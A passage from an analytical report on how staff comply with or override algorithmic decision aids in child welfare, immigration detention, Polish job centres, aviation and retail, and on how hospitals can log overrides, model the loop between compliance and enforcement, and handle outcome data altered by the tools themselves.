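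Staff also had to explain each override in writing. The tool's designers meant this to make staff stop and think, and to give them a way to report errors. Staff found it tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. When replies came, some only explained why the score was right, and some staff stopped sending feedback. They believed they had come to disagree with the tool less often.

These accounts support the link from enforcement to compliance and suggest that an organisation can reduce overrides just by ignoring the reasons for them. However, they come from thirteen people, and yearly override rates would be a better test. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), in its own review of the research, says that supervisors regularly override the tool, but the only rate it gives is from an early study, in which they overrode about a quarter of mandatory investigations.

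The county has changed its rules since then. A score of 18 to 20 now defaults to "investigate" if the household has a child under 16, and a score of 12 or less defaults to "do not investigate" if every child is at least seven. In both cases the screener sees a label instead of the number, and a supervisor can change the decision. The default against investigating extends the tool's influence to low-risk families, while the under-16 condition exempts some older teenagers from the default to investigate. Allegheny County Department of Human Services attributes such changes to its leaders, comments from staff and its own data, so the changes aren't evidence that high compliance led to stricter enforcement.

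The county also has a practical reason not to enforce every high score. One screener estimated that following the tool every time would lead to enough investigations to require at least 50% more caseworkers. Caseworkers complained to one supervisor about investigations she had approved under pressure, and she could not easily explain them because caseworkers do not see the score. Supervisors had to deal with both an analytics team that wanted fewer overrides and colleagues who had to do the extra work.

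Overrides also affected fairness. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) found that staff made decisions with smaller racial disparities than the tool alone would have produced. The county's review cites a study in which the tool narrowed the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates among the highest-risk reports from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Both findings can be true, because one compares staff with the tool and the other compares practice before and after the tool was introduced. If they are, forcing staff to follow every score would lose some of the reduction in disparities.

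### Caseworkers who changed the inputs

Staff can also get round a tool by changing the information they enter. For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues spent eight months at a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest, attending 55 meetings and interviewing 20 people. State law required caseworkers there to score each foster child's mental health needs with a tool called CANS. The tool then recommended a level of foster care and calculated how much the state would pay the foster parents.

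Caseworkers could not override the payment the tool calculated. When foster parents thought it was too low, caseworkers raised the child's scores until the tool produced an acceptable figure. They did this partly to protect the child, since foster parents who felt underpaid might give up the placement. Caseworkers also repeated the assessment every six months, looking only at the previous 30 days' behaviour, so foster parents who helped a child to recover could expect a pay cut.

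New caseworkers learned from colleagues how to adjust the scores. The agency judged caseworkers each year partly on whether they submitted the assessments on time, which encouraged them to finish the form whether or not it was accurate. Compliance was complete on paper because staff filled in every form and the state paid what the tool calculated. But supervisors told the researchers that the assessments now focused little on children's mental health, which was their original purpose.

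The agency treated another tool differently. This one guided team discussions of a child's trauma by scoring seven areas, and most staff liked it. Managers refused to combine the scores into a single index, which they thought people would be more likely to manipulate. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, add that the tool needed a lot of investment from the agency to work well, so copying the form alone would probably achieve little.

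Allegheny County had tried to prevent staff from manipulating its score by telling them little about how it worked. Staff responded by running the tool with and without particular relatives to see what changed. One said that, when entering allegations, they avoided going "super crazy on allegations" if they thought it would raise the score unfairly. Secrecy therefore made manipulation less precise but did not prevent it. It also made it harder for staff to judge when the tool was wrong.

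### A detention tool that moved towards its users

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) adopted its Risk Classification Assessment in 2012, under the Obama administration, partly to reduce unnecessary detention. The tool rated each arrested migrant's danger to the public and risk of absconding as low, medium or high. *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2021) describes the four recommendations it could then give: detain without bond, detain but allow release on bond, let a supervisor decide, or release. An officer could disagree, and the main formal requirement for doing so was to type an explanation. A supervisor made the final decision.

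Officers often objected, usually because they wanted a tougher decision. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, analysed 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016. Officers disagreed with an early version of the tool in about 33% of the cases it rated as a low danger to the public and 18% of those it rated as a high danger. In January 2014, headquarters told its field offices that it was changing the scoring. One stated aim was to reduce how often supervisors needed to override the tool.

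The main changes were these:

| Date | Change to the tool | Stated or likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | More weight on criminal records, so fewer people rated as low danger | To match supervisors' decisions and ICE's priorities |
| February 2015 | Flight risk tied to recent entry and removal orders; bond recommendation removed | To match President Obama's new enforcement priorities |
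| June 2017 | Release recommendation removed | Not established; a new administration had taken office in January |

The dates for the removal of bond and release are approximate. They come from a court declaration published by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020), whose analyst inferred them from the data. Only the 2014 change has a documented link to overrides. Officers using the version in use from 2015 disagreed with about 20% of low-danger ratings and 2% of high-danger ones.

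Changing a tool in this way can raise the compliance rate without improving any decisions. Suppose officers want to detain everyone in a group of 1,000 people, and the tool recommends releasing 300 of them. The officers override it 300 times, so the compliance rate is 70%. If officials edit the tool so that it recommends releasing only 50, compliance rises to 95%, although the officers still detain everyone.

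Officers also came to agree with the tool more often. In the year after the 2012 election, their rate of disagreement fell from 30% to just over 15%, although the tool had not changed. Shortly before the 2016 election, the rate rose from about 4% to almost 14%, again without a change to the tool. The officers' union endorsed Donald Trump on a Monday that September, and by Wednesday officers were objecting to 53% of low-danger ratings, against an average of 26% around that time. The tool had not become twice as inaccurate in two days, so a rise in overrides may be due more to the staff than to the tool.

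The changed tool then affected the decisions of officers and their supervisors. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, measured the effect of suddenly removing the tool's release recommendation in 2017. Releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's recommendation.

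Together, these findings resemble a reinforcing loop. Officers' preference for detention led officials to make the tool harsher, and the harsher tool led to more detention and closer policing of the remaining exceptions. The evidence for this loop is weakest in 2017, because the new administration favoured detention and may have influenced supervisors directly. Koulish and Evans found that by 2019 ICE detained nearly every migrant without bond, whatever their risk level. Evans directs an immigrant rights clinic and both openly criticise ICE, but the figures come from the agency's own records.

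### Polish job centres, where staff moved towards the tool

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk asked each person questions from the screen, and the software scored each answer from 0 to 8, according to GISWatch, a digital rights publication. The total score determined the person's profile, and the profile determined what help they could apply for. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, reports that about 2% of people got the first profile, 65% the second and 33% the third. People with the third profile were less likely to receive help.

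Clerks could change a profile but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* lists lack of time and fear of supervisors among the reasons. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the government had introduced profiling partly to make clerks' choices more uniform, and it kept the scoring rules secret. A clerk who suspected a mistake would therefore have struggled to show where it was.

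The clerks complied with the software without necessarily approving of it. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Clerks may also have accepted the software's results less often than the low override rate suggests, because they conducted the interview and entered the answers, and could have influenced the profile without recording an override. Unemployed people also tried to game the questions.

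There is no sign that clerks' compliance led Polish managers to tighten enforcement, perhaps because it was already tight. Pressure to end profiling came largely from outside the job centres. A review found profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory, the Human Rights Commissioner challenged it in court, and the government scrapped it.

The American officers had several advantages over the Polish clerks. Their supervisors often shared their views, their union was politically active, and they faced more blame for releasing someone dangerous than for detaining someone harmless. The Polish clerks did not have time to override a profile, and they risked annoying a supervisor if they did. In both countries recorded disagreement became rare, or at least rarer. A manager who saw only the compliance rate could not tell whether officials had changed the tool to suit the staff or the staff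 had given up overriding it.

### Airlines and manual flying

An airliner's autopilot steers the aircraft, and a related display called the flight director shows pilots where to steer if they fly by hand. Pilots can switch off the autopilot with a button, but this adds to their workload and may go against company policy. Many airlines have told pilots to use as much automation as they can, with good reason, because it reduces fatigue and usually flies more precisely than pilots do.

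Asiana's automation policy became an issue after its Flight 214 struck a sea wall while landing in San Francisco in July 2013, killing three passengers. The crew mismanaged the descent and did not notice in time that the automatic throttle was no longer maintaining their speed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Asiana encouraged full use of automation and discouraged manual flying on ordinary flights. It concluded that more manual flying would have better prepared the airline's pilots for such an approach. One accident can't show how much of the problem was lost skill, and the investigators also criticised the crew's training and the complexity of the automation.

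A 2014 experiment by Stephen Casner and colleagues gives a better idea of which skills fade. They tested sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation switched off. Even pilots who said they seldom practised could still handle the controls fairly well. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. The finding fits one reading of the Polish colonoscopy results, that people who rely on a machine stop looking for what it normally finds.

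Regulators responded by encouraging some manual flying and requiring practice. In January 2013, before the Asiana crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advised airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. That November it issued a rule requiring airlines, from 2019, to give pilots simulator training that includes manual departures and arrivals. The rule arose mainly from an earlier crash in which the crew had mishandled a stall, so it was not simply a response to airlines' automation policies.

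Aviation is therefore an example of an outside authority weakening the loop between reliance on automation and loss of skill. It is less clear how well this worked. In 2016 the transport department's inspector general found that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. The simulator rule at least guarantees pilots some practice, whatever their airline's policy on hand-flying during ordinary flights.

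### Shops and offices

Businesses can sometimes measure directly whether overrides help. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer, where software decided what to stock and merchants could normally overrule it. On average, the merchants' overrides reduced profit by nearly 6%. But they increased profit on products whose sales were still growing, for which the software had less useful history. The retailer would have done best by restricting overrides on older products and allowing them on newer ones.

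Monitoring can also make staff rely less on a tool. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 remote workers in the United States to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. An evaluator's feedback affected whether each worker got a longer contract. Workers followed the recommendations less when the evaluator could see how much they relied on them, and their work got worse. They seem to have worried that relying on AI would make them look less capable.

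The opposite happened in Allegheny County, where staff who knew analysts were counting overrides felt pressure to agree with the tool. The difference probably comes from what people think the observer wants. A junior doctor might follow a tool more closely if her hospital reports override rates, but less closely if a senior colleague is watching and she wants to look independent.

People may also defer to a tool when they face no threat of a penalty. In *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, Liel and Zalmanson (2025) propose that algorithms exert their own social pressure because workplaces treat them as legitimate, and ran four studies modelled on conformity research. If they are right, removing penalties would not be enough to make staff feel free to override the tool.

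Managers' feedback can also affect compliance. *Toward Artificial Intelligence Compliance*, a 2025 study in the journal *Information Systems Research*, used surveys, personnel records and system logs to follow 303 employees. Positive feedback on their performance increased compliance and negative feedback reduced it. A randomised experiment supported both results. The effects were stronger among employees with a stronger "AI identity" (roughly, seeing the use of AI as part of who they were at work).

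In that study, compliance meant following the company's policies on using AI, so an employee could comply by rejecting a bad output if the policy told her to check it. The study therefore can't show that praise makes people accept more outputs. It does suggest a possible cycle in which managers criticise staff whose compliance is low, the criticism reduces compliance further, and the managers see more and more reason to criticise.

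### What carries over to hospitals

The Allegheny findings probably apply best to hospitals. Screeners, like nurses, make urgent decisions with incomplete information, and a supervisor can overrule them. A hospital that discusses override rates every month should expect staff to infer a limit even if it has never set one. But hospitals can find some mistakes sooner. A blood culture can reveal a false sepsis alarm within days, whereas Allegheny County may never learn that a family it left alone needed help.

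Clinicians are likely to manipulate inputs mainly where they enter their own judgements. A nurse can change how she describes a patient's confusion more easily than she can alter a laboratory result. If hospitals use a score based on such judgements to decide funding or access to treatment, they should expect people to adjust the score, as the English rheumatologists did.

The detention case points to a risk for hospitals, which commonly raise an alert's threshold or switch it off when clinicians keep overriding it. This is often sensible, and right if the alert is usually wrong, but it can also build a bad habit into the tool. For example, if doctors routinely dismiss reports of pain from one group of patients, a tool adjusted to reduce overrides would give those reports too little weight as well. The hospital needs to know whether the overrides were appropriate before it changes the tool.

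Differences in power may produce both the American and the Polish outcomes within the same hospital. Senior doctors who dislike a tool can often get it changed, while nurses and temporary staff are more likely to adapt to it. No one has tested this, but it would be a reason to study overrides separately for each profession.

A retailer can block overrides on half its products to see what happens, because it may lose money on a badly stocked shelf but can correct it the next month. A hospital could not ethically stop clinicians from rejecting a dangerous recommendation. The retailer's finding about newer products may still apply in medicine to patients whose conditions are rare in the records used to train the tool.

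Aviation is the hardest of these fields for healthcare to copy. Pilots can practise rare emergencies in realistic simulators, and a loud warning usually sounds when the autopilot disconnects, whereas a decision aid that is wrong about a patient may give no warning. Pilots are also on board, so they share the danger if they accept a bad instruction, unlike a nurse who follows a wrong alert.

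## Measuring the loop in a hospital's own records

To look for a loop between compliance and enforcement, a hospital needs a log of what clinicians did with each of the decision aid's outputs, a dated log of how managers responded, and independent judgements of whether the clinicians were right. Electronic records hold most of the data on clinicians' actions. Logs of managers' responses are probably rarer, because a manager can question a nurse about an override without the software recording it.

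### Logging outputs and responses

For every output, the log should record the time, the unit, the patient, the version of the tool, what the output directed, who saw it, what that person did and any reason they gave. American record software can already export much of this. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), a certification standard from the federal office that oversees such software, lists the intervention, the action taken, any feedback, the user, the date and the location. According to ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024), this applies to "evidence-based" tools, so a hospital may have to ask its vendor for the same record of a predictive model such as a sepsis score. A rule that takes effect on 28 December 2026 ends developers' duties under this standard to disclose certain details of their decision aids and to manage the risks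 of predictive ones, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). Because the standard is changing, a hospital that depends on the export should probably write it into its contract.

The hospital then has to decide what counts as compliance. HL7's *StructureDefinition CDSHooksFeedback*, a technical standard for recording responses to decision aids, allows only two outcomes, accepted and overridden. But clinicians also postpone. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers 1,243 firings of an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 60% of them and postponed another 15% by choosing "remind me next visit". Postponed outputs need their own code, or the compliance rate will depend on whether a programmer classed them as accepted or overridden. *Evaluation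 of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* sensibly counts a response only if the clinician did something clinical, such as placing an order or documenting a diagnosis, so that clicking "OK" alone isn't treated as compliance.

A hospital's log can count an alert as accepted when the doctor actually overrode it. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, compared 382 medication alerts from an emergency department in Seoul with the patients' records. The log listed 182 of these alerts as accepted, but doctors had overridden at least 155 of them, typically by dropping the order and then prescribing the same thing again within 48 hours. An earlier study at the hospital, based only on the log, found an override rate of 62%, while the record review found 93%. Some of the gap may come from a new alert database and from the review's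 selection of alerts that doctors often overrode. Still, a hospital that doesn't check for repeat orders could badly overstate compliance.

It also helps to save the clinician's plan from just before the output appeared, as Korom and colleagues could do at Penda Health in Nairobi. A nurse who orders the blood test because of the alert and one who was about to order it anyway both comply, but the tool influenced only the first.

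### Logging enforcement

Each entry in the enforcement log should give the date, the unit, what the manager did and which override or figure prompted it. The log should cover queries, reprimands, new approval rules and changed targets, as well as relaxations, such as an audit that lapses. When managers change a target, they should record why. NaviHealth's move from 3% to 1% is hard to explain because there is no such record.

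Managers will forget informal pressure or not think of it as enforcement. In Allegheny County, staff inferred a limit on overrides from monthly meetings, although no one had announced one. Each quarter, the hospital could use a short anonymous survey to ask clinicians whether anyone had questioned them about an override, and compare their answers with the managers' entries.

One convenient measure of enforcement is the share of overrides that lead to a query or a more serious response. The hospital should also record the number of queries, because the share can rise without any change in what managers do. If the quality department queries 20 overrides every month while overrides fall from 150 to 30, the share rises from 13% to 67%.

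### Reviewing a random sample

The compliance rate doesn't show whether clinicians were right, so reviewers have to read some of the records. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, describe a procedure that other hospitals could copy. At two hospitals in Riyadh, they first used 100 random alerts to develop criteria and check how well the reviewers agreed. Two reviewers then judged 307 overrides independently and discussed their disagreements, with a third pharmacist available to settle any that remained.

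The number of cases depends on how precise the answer must be. To estimate a share *p* to within a margin *e* at 95% confidence, reviewers need about

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *e*².

The required sample is largest when the share is one half. A margin of error of 10 percentage points then requires 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 cases, and a margin of 5 points requires four times as many, about 384. Each group the hospital wants to describe separately needs its own sample of this size, so 96 overrides from the whole hospital provide little information about any one ward. If a ward has only 30 overrides in the period, reviewers can read them all.

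Reviewers who sample some kinds of output more heavily than others have to correct for it afterwards. Alsaidan and colleagues judged 79% of their sampled overrides appropriate. They had sampled similar numbers of most alert types, although nearly 80% of alerts in practice were duplicate-drug warnings. Weighting each type by its actual number of overrides raises the figure to about 87%.

Reviewers should not know whether a case comes from before or after enforcement tightened, or how often the clinician overrides. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, reviewers knew that the sample included frequent overriders but not any individual's rate. Their agreement was unusually high, with a kappa of 0.93, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means complete agreement. Park and colleagues got 0.28 for whether the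 doctor's response was appropriate. At Penda, 108 trained physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool reached only 0.22 to 0.29 on whether a visit contained an error. Clear written criteria for a narrow question, such as whether a drug is safe for a patient with weak kidneys, probably help a lot.

### Why accepted outputs need review too

Reviewing only overrides can make a worsening situation look like an improvement. In an invented example, a tool produces 1,000 outputs before enforcement tightens and 1,000 afterwards, with 100 wrong in each set.

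| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed | 810 | 890 |
| Right outputs overridden | 90 | 10 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs followed | 40 | 80 |
| **Compliance rate** | 85% | 97% |
| **Appropriate share of overrides** | 40% | 67% |
| **Wrong share of accepted outputs** | 4.7% | 8.2% |

Staff now follow 80 wrong outputs, up from 40, and their overrides expose 20 tool errors, down from 60. A manager who looks at compliance and reviews a sample of overrides would see improvement in both, because staff follow the tool more often and are more often right when they override it. The share of appropriate overrides rose only because enforcement discouraged bad overrides even more than good ones. Staff also follow 80 more right outputs than before, so whether patients gain overall depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

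The 80 wrong outputs that staff followed appear only among the accepted ones. This problem, known as verification bias, arises whenever someone checks results after only one kind of decision. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) describes a model in which a doctor learns whether a machine was right only when she acts, for instance by taking a biopsy, so she may never find out how good the machine is, however long she uses it.

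Checking accepted outputs can reveal cases where the clinician should not have followed the aid, which a review of overrides would miss. In Park and colleagues' review, only 21 of 382 alerts were clearly accepted, and the reviewers thought that 8 of those were unsuitable for the patient and that the doctor should not have followed them. These numbers are very small and come from alerts with a bad reputation.

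Accepted outputs need a larger sample because errors among them are rarer. In the invented example, reviewers who sampled 96 from each period would expect to find four or five wrong outputs before enforcement and eight after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They would need about 750 from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Reviewers' mistakes also matter more for accepted outputs. If reviewers misjudged 5% of the 810 correct outputs that staff followed before enforcement, they would add about 40 false errors to the 40 real ones. A second reviewer should therefore check every accepted output that the first judges wrong.

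A tool can also fail to flag an error. At Penda, reviewers found treatment errors in 34% of the visits where AI Consult's last check of the treatment was green. This was half the rate for visits that ended on red, so the colours were informative, but errors were still common after a green result. A hospital's review should therefore include some patients who had no alert.

### Plotting the two series

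With both logs in place, the hospital can plot monthly compliance and enforcement for each unit and mark the dates when the tool changed. In the months after compliance rises, enforcement should tend to rise if the loop is reinforcing and fall if it is balancing. An average for the whole hospital could hide both patterns, for example if enforcement is rising on surgical wards while falling on medical wards. Small units need quarterly figures, because on a ward with 30 outputs a month, a single override changes monthly compliance by about 3 percentage points.

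The order in which enforcement and compliance change is only a clue to whether one caused the other, because both may be responses to something else. A manager who expects an inspection in June may start querying overrides in April, but staff who have heard about the inspection may already have begun to comply.

### Loop gain

A two-line model makes the idea of a loop more exact. Let *x* be the rise in the compliance rate above its baseline, and *y* the rise in enforcement above its own baseline, measured for example as the share of overrides that lead to a query. Then

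*x*(next) = *a*·*x* + *b*·*y*

*y*(next) = *d*·*y* + *g*·*x* + *s*.

The numbers *a* and *d* are the fractions of this month's rises in compliance and enforcement that last into the next month. The effect of enforcement on next month's compliance is *b*, and the effect of compliance on next month's enforcement is *g*. The term *s* is a steady outside push, such as pressure from a payer. If *b* is positive, the loop is reinforcing when *g* is positive and balancing when *g* is negative.

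Suppose *a* and *d* are both 0.5, *b* is 0.4 and *g* is 0.3. If enforcement rises by 10 points and stays there, compliance rises by 4 points in the first month. In the second month half of that remains and enforcement adds another 4, which makes 6, and the total gradually approaches 8. If compliance then stays 8 points up, enforcement rises by 2.4 points in a month and eventually by 4.8. The original 10 points have come back as 4.8, so the loop gain is 0.48. In general,

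loop gain = *b*·*g* / ((1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)).

The next table uses the same values of *a*, *b* and *d*, sets *s* at 0.05 and varies *g*. Compliance starts at 80%, so it can rise by at most 20 percentage points.

| *g* | Loop gain | Rise after 4 months | Rise after 12 months | Where compliance settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.48 | 5.3 points | 5.4 points | 5.4 points up |
| 0 | 0 | 5.5 points | 8.0 points | 8 points up |
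| 0.3 | 0.48 | 5.7 points | 12.8 points | 15.4 points up |
| 0.7 | 1.12 | 6.1 points | 20 points | At its limit |

With no response from managers, the outside push raises compliance by 8 points. A gain of 0.48 nearly doubles that rise, because the first pass around the loop adds a further 3.8 points, the second 1.8, and so on. A gain of −0.48 cuts the rise to 5.4 points. With a gain of 1.12, each pass adds more than the one before, and compliance reaches 100% in the eleventh month.

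After four months, though, the highest and lowest results differ by less than a point. A hospital that has just tightened its rules can't tell from the first few compliance reports whether the feedback it has started will level off.

The model also assumes that effects stay proportional, which they won't in practice. When compliance is near 100%, only the most determined overriders remain, and extra pressure may achieve little. A hospital with a tipping point would behave differently on each side of it. The gain is therefore best read as describing the loop near its present levels of compliance and enforcement.

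### Estimating the two effects

To estimate *b* or *g*, the hospital needs something that changes either compliance or enforcement first, preferably at different times in different units. Correlating the two isn't enough, because each affects the other.

Suppose the hospital introduces monthly queries about overrides in six wards in March and in six more in September, choosing at random which wards go first. In March, the share of overrides that managers query rises by 10 percentage points more in the first six wards than in the others. Between February and April, compliance rises by 6 points in the first six and by 2 points in the others. The 2-point rise presumably reflects something that affected all the wards, so enforcement accounts for the other 4 points, and *b* is 4/10, or 0.4. If enforcement stays the same and the gap in compliance grows from 4 points to 6 in May, half of April's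 effect has carried over, so *a* is 0.5. The hospital can estimate *d* from how quickly queries decline after a one-off push, such as a visit from inspectors.

Researchers often use this kind of comparison to evaluate decision aids. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a study that followed 94 nursing homes with an AI feature in their records and 124 without it over 11 quarters. Researchers use such comparisons much less often to study enforcement, which makes the VHA's randomised threat especially valuable.

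Penda came close to an estimate of *b*. Its managers tracked how often a visit ended with a red warning unresolved. At first this happened in 35–40% of visits, about the same as in a silent group, where the tool ran in the background and clinicians could not see its warnings. Managers then began personal coaching and showed each clinician how they ranked against colleagues. The rate fell to 20% but stayed at 40% in the silent group, so easier patients or a more lenient tool are unlikely to explain the fall. But Penda also made the tool much faster over the same period, so the fall can't all be attributed to coaching. Penda could have separated the two effects by introducing the faster version and the coaching at different times in different clinics.

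Estimating *g* is harder, because the hospital must change compliance without directly changing enforcement, which it might do by introducing a simpler ordering screen. Suppose the screen raises compliance by 10 points in the wards that have it. If, a month later, the share of overrides that managers query has risen by 3 points more in those wards than elsewhere, *g* is 0.3. If it has fallen by 3 points more than elsewhere, *g* is −0.3. This works only if managers don't launch a new audit along with the screen. The share may also rise partly because there are fewer overrides, even if managers query the same number.

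For both estimates, the comparison wards should be ones that have not changed yet, because compliance may still be rising in wards that changed earlier. Staff who move between wards also tell colleagues about the rules, which shrinks the difference that both estimates measure. The VHA's regional managers had a similar effect when they imposed oversight on every centre.

The resulting estimate of the gain will usually be imprecise. If *b* could plausibly be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 and *g* anything from 0 to 0.6, the gain could be anywhere from 0 to 1.44. Errors in *a* and *d* also matter. If both are 0.7 rather than 0.5, the gain in the worked example rises from 0.48 to 1.33, even with *b* and *g* unchanged. A hospital with a dozen wards will probably learn the sign of *g* long before it can tell whether the gain is below one. The sign is still useful because it shows whether managers tend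 to tighten or relax enforcement when staff comply.

### What can mislead

Compliance and enforcement can rise together because something else drives both. A keen new sepsis lead might train the nurses and also start auditing them. Workload is another shared cause. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* notes that override rates for one emergency department alert depended on how many patients there were and how ill they were.

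Comparing patients by how staff responded has the same weakness. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* discusses a study in which deaths were 18.7% lower among patients when staff confirmed their sepsis alerts within three hours. Staff may respond faster on well-staffed shifts, when patients would do better anyway. Staggering changes in enforcement across wards accounts for causes that affect all wards alike. It does not account for a hospital choosing to start enforcement where compliance has just been worst, since compliance on some of those wards would have recovered anyway.

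The reasons clinicians give for overriding alerts are weak evidence that the overrides were justified. In Riyadh, doctors overrode 4.2 million alerts. They selected no reason for 38% of them, and for another 43% they chose "physician approved override", which doesn't explain the decision. Of the 13,461 reasons they typed, 68% were nonsense such as "Gjgfh". Plausible reasons need checking too. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, the most common reason for overriding a drug interaction warning was "will monitor as recommended", and reviewers judged 158 of 496 overrides inappropriate. A hospital can check whether anyone ordered the monitoring. After enforcement tightens, the logged reasons will probably look more plausible whether or not decisions have improved, so reviewers should judge each decision from the rest of the record.

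Compliance can rise because the tool has changed rather than the staff's behaviour, as with ICE's detention tool. A hospital that raises an alert's threshold can check for this by running the old version silently for a few months to see which alerts have disappeared. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* criticises the VHA for having updated STORM's model only once, but a stable model makes compliance figures easier to interpret.

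A tool's accuracy can shift even when no one edits it. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in a large Russian healthcare organisation. Their models and thresholds stayed the same, but the performance of all four drifted from its pre-launch level. Missing and late input data gave some early warning, so the log should also record when inputs are missing or late.

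### Outcome data that the tool has altered

The hospital still needs reviewers to judge each output, because when staff act on an output, they change the patient outcome that would have shown whether it was right.

Good treatment can make a correct warning look false. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would deteriorate without help. If staff treat all 100 and treatment prevents three in four of those deteriorations, only 10 patients deteriorate, and the tool seems to have raised 90 false alarms instead of 60. The same tool therefore looks less accurate as compliance rises.

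In *The early warning paradox*, Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) tested how well haemoglobin and age, each on its own, predicted death within 24 hours at King's College Hospital in London. Haemoglobin, which falls when a patient bleeds, did no better than chance, while age did far better. They attribute the difference to doctors being able to treat bleeding but not age. The experiment doesn't prove that treatment caused haemoglobin's poor result, but that result is no reason for doctors to ignore haemoglobin.

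Bad treatment can make a wrong prediction look correct. If a tool wrongly labels a patient as dying and doctors switch him to palliative care, he may die, and his death then counts as a correct prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that a tool can harm patients in this way while its measured accuracy stays good. Reviewers should therefore make a first judgement from what the clinician could have known when the output appeared, before learning what happened to the patient.

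High compliance may also delay the discovery that a tool has gone wrong. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) simulated clinicians who ignored a tool's score, treated in proportion to it, or followed it almost completely. In one scenario, more trust substantially delayed the monitoring alarm. In another, it made little difference because the patients left to monitor included more of those whose risk had changed most.

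The damage can build up if developers retrain the tool on these records. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, simulated this with intensive care data. Their model predicted death within 48 hours, and each false prediction of death had a probability *p* of turning into a recorded death. As they retrained the model every year on the altered records, it got worse at predicting who would really have died, while its performance against the recorded deaths could look stable or even improve. A silent trial before launch would not have revealed the problem, because nobody acts on the tool's outputs during one.

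The damage was smaller when *p* was lower, and *p* depends partly on the chance that a clinician follows a wrong output. In the 1,000-output example, stricter enforcement raises that chance from 40% to 80%, which would double *p* if everything else stayed the same.

Real tools may lose less performance when retrained. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, which predicts deterioration on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. They used surveys and chart reviews of 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert prevented an outcome, and then simulated retraining. Each round reduced the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, by less than 2%, but the losses added up. It may help to leave patients who had an alert and did not deteriorate out of the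 retraining data. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes work in which repeated updates increased false alarms while AUC looked stable, and retraining on the full history was safer than using only recent data.

In theory, retraining need not amplify a tool's influence. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) finds that repeated retraining tends to pick out the causes of an outcome that don't depend on the model, even when they are weaker than the model's own effect. This result relies on predictions feeding back into outcomes in a regular, linear way. A threshold that sends one patient to palliative care and not the next affects outcomes less regularly, so the result offers a hospital only mild reassurance.

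The cleanest solution is to withhold the score from some patients' clinicians. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) explains that either the control group of a randomised trial or a temporary pause in the treatment that the model triggers gives an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) considers a permanent version, in which a small group of patients always goes without the score, and any benefit it brings, so that developers have clean data for retraining.

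They may also escape harm. Logan Ellis and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which pop-up alerts for sudden kidney injury got doctors to provide more of the recommended care. At the non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% of those whose doctors saw no alert.

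## Deciding how strongly to enforce a decision aid

At the non-teaching hospitals in the kidney-alert trial, a rule requiring doctors to act on every alert might have made things worse. But clinicians who are free to ignore a decision aid also ignore many outputs that would have helped their patients. How strongly a hospital should enforce a tool's use depends on which problem is bigger for that tool.

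### Why a hospital might enforce strictly

Clinicians override most alerts, including many good ones. *A survey of factors affecting clinician acceptance of clinical decision support* (Sittig, Krall and colleagues, 2006) cited studies in which clinicians overrode or ignored 54% to 91% of a system's suggestions. The researchers who ran those studies thought nearly all the alerts were sound and that most observers would call ignoring them bad practice.

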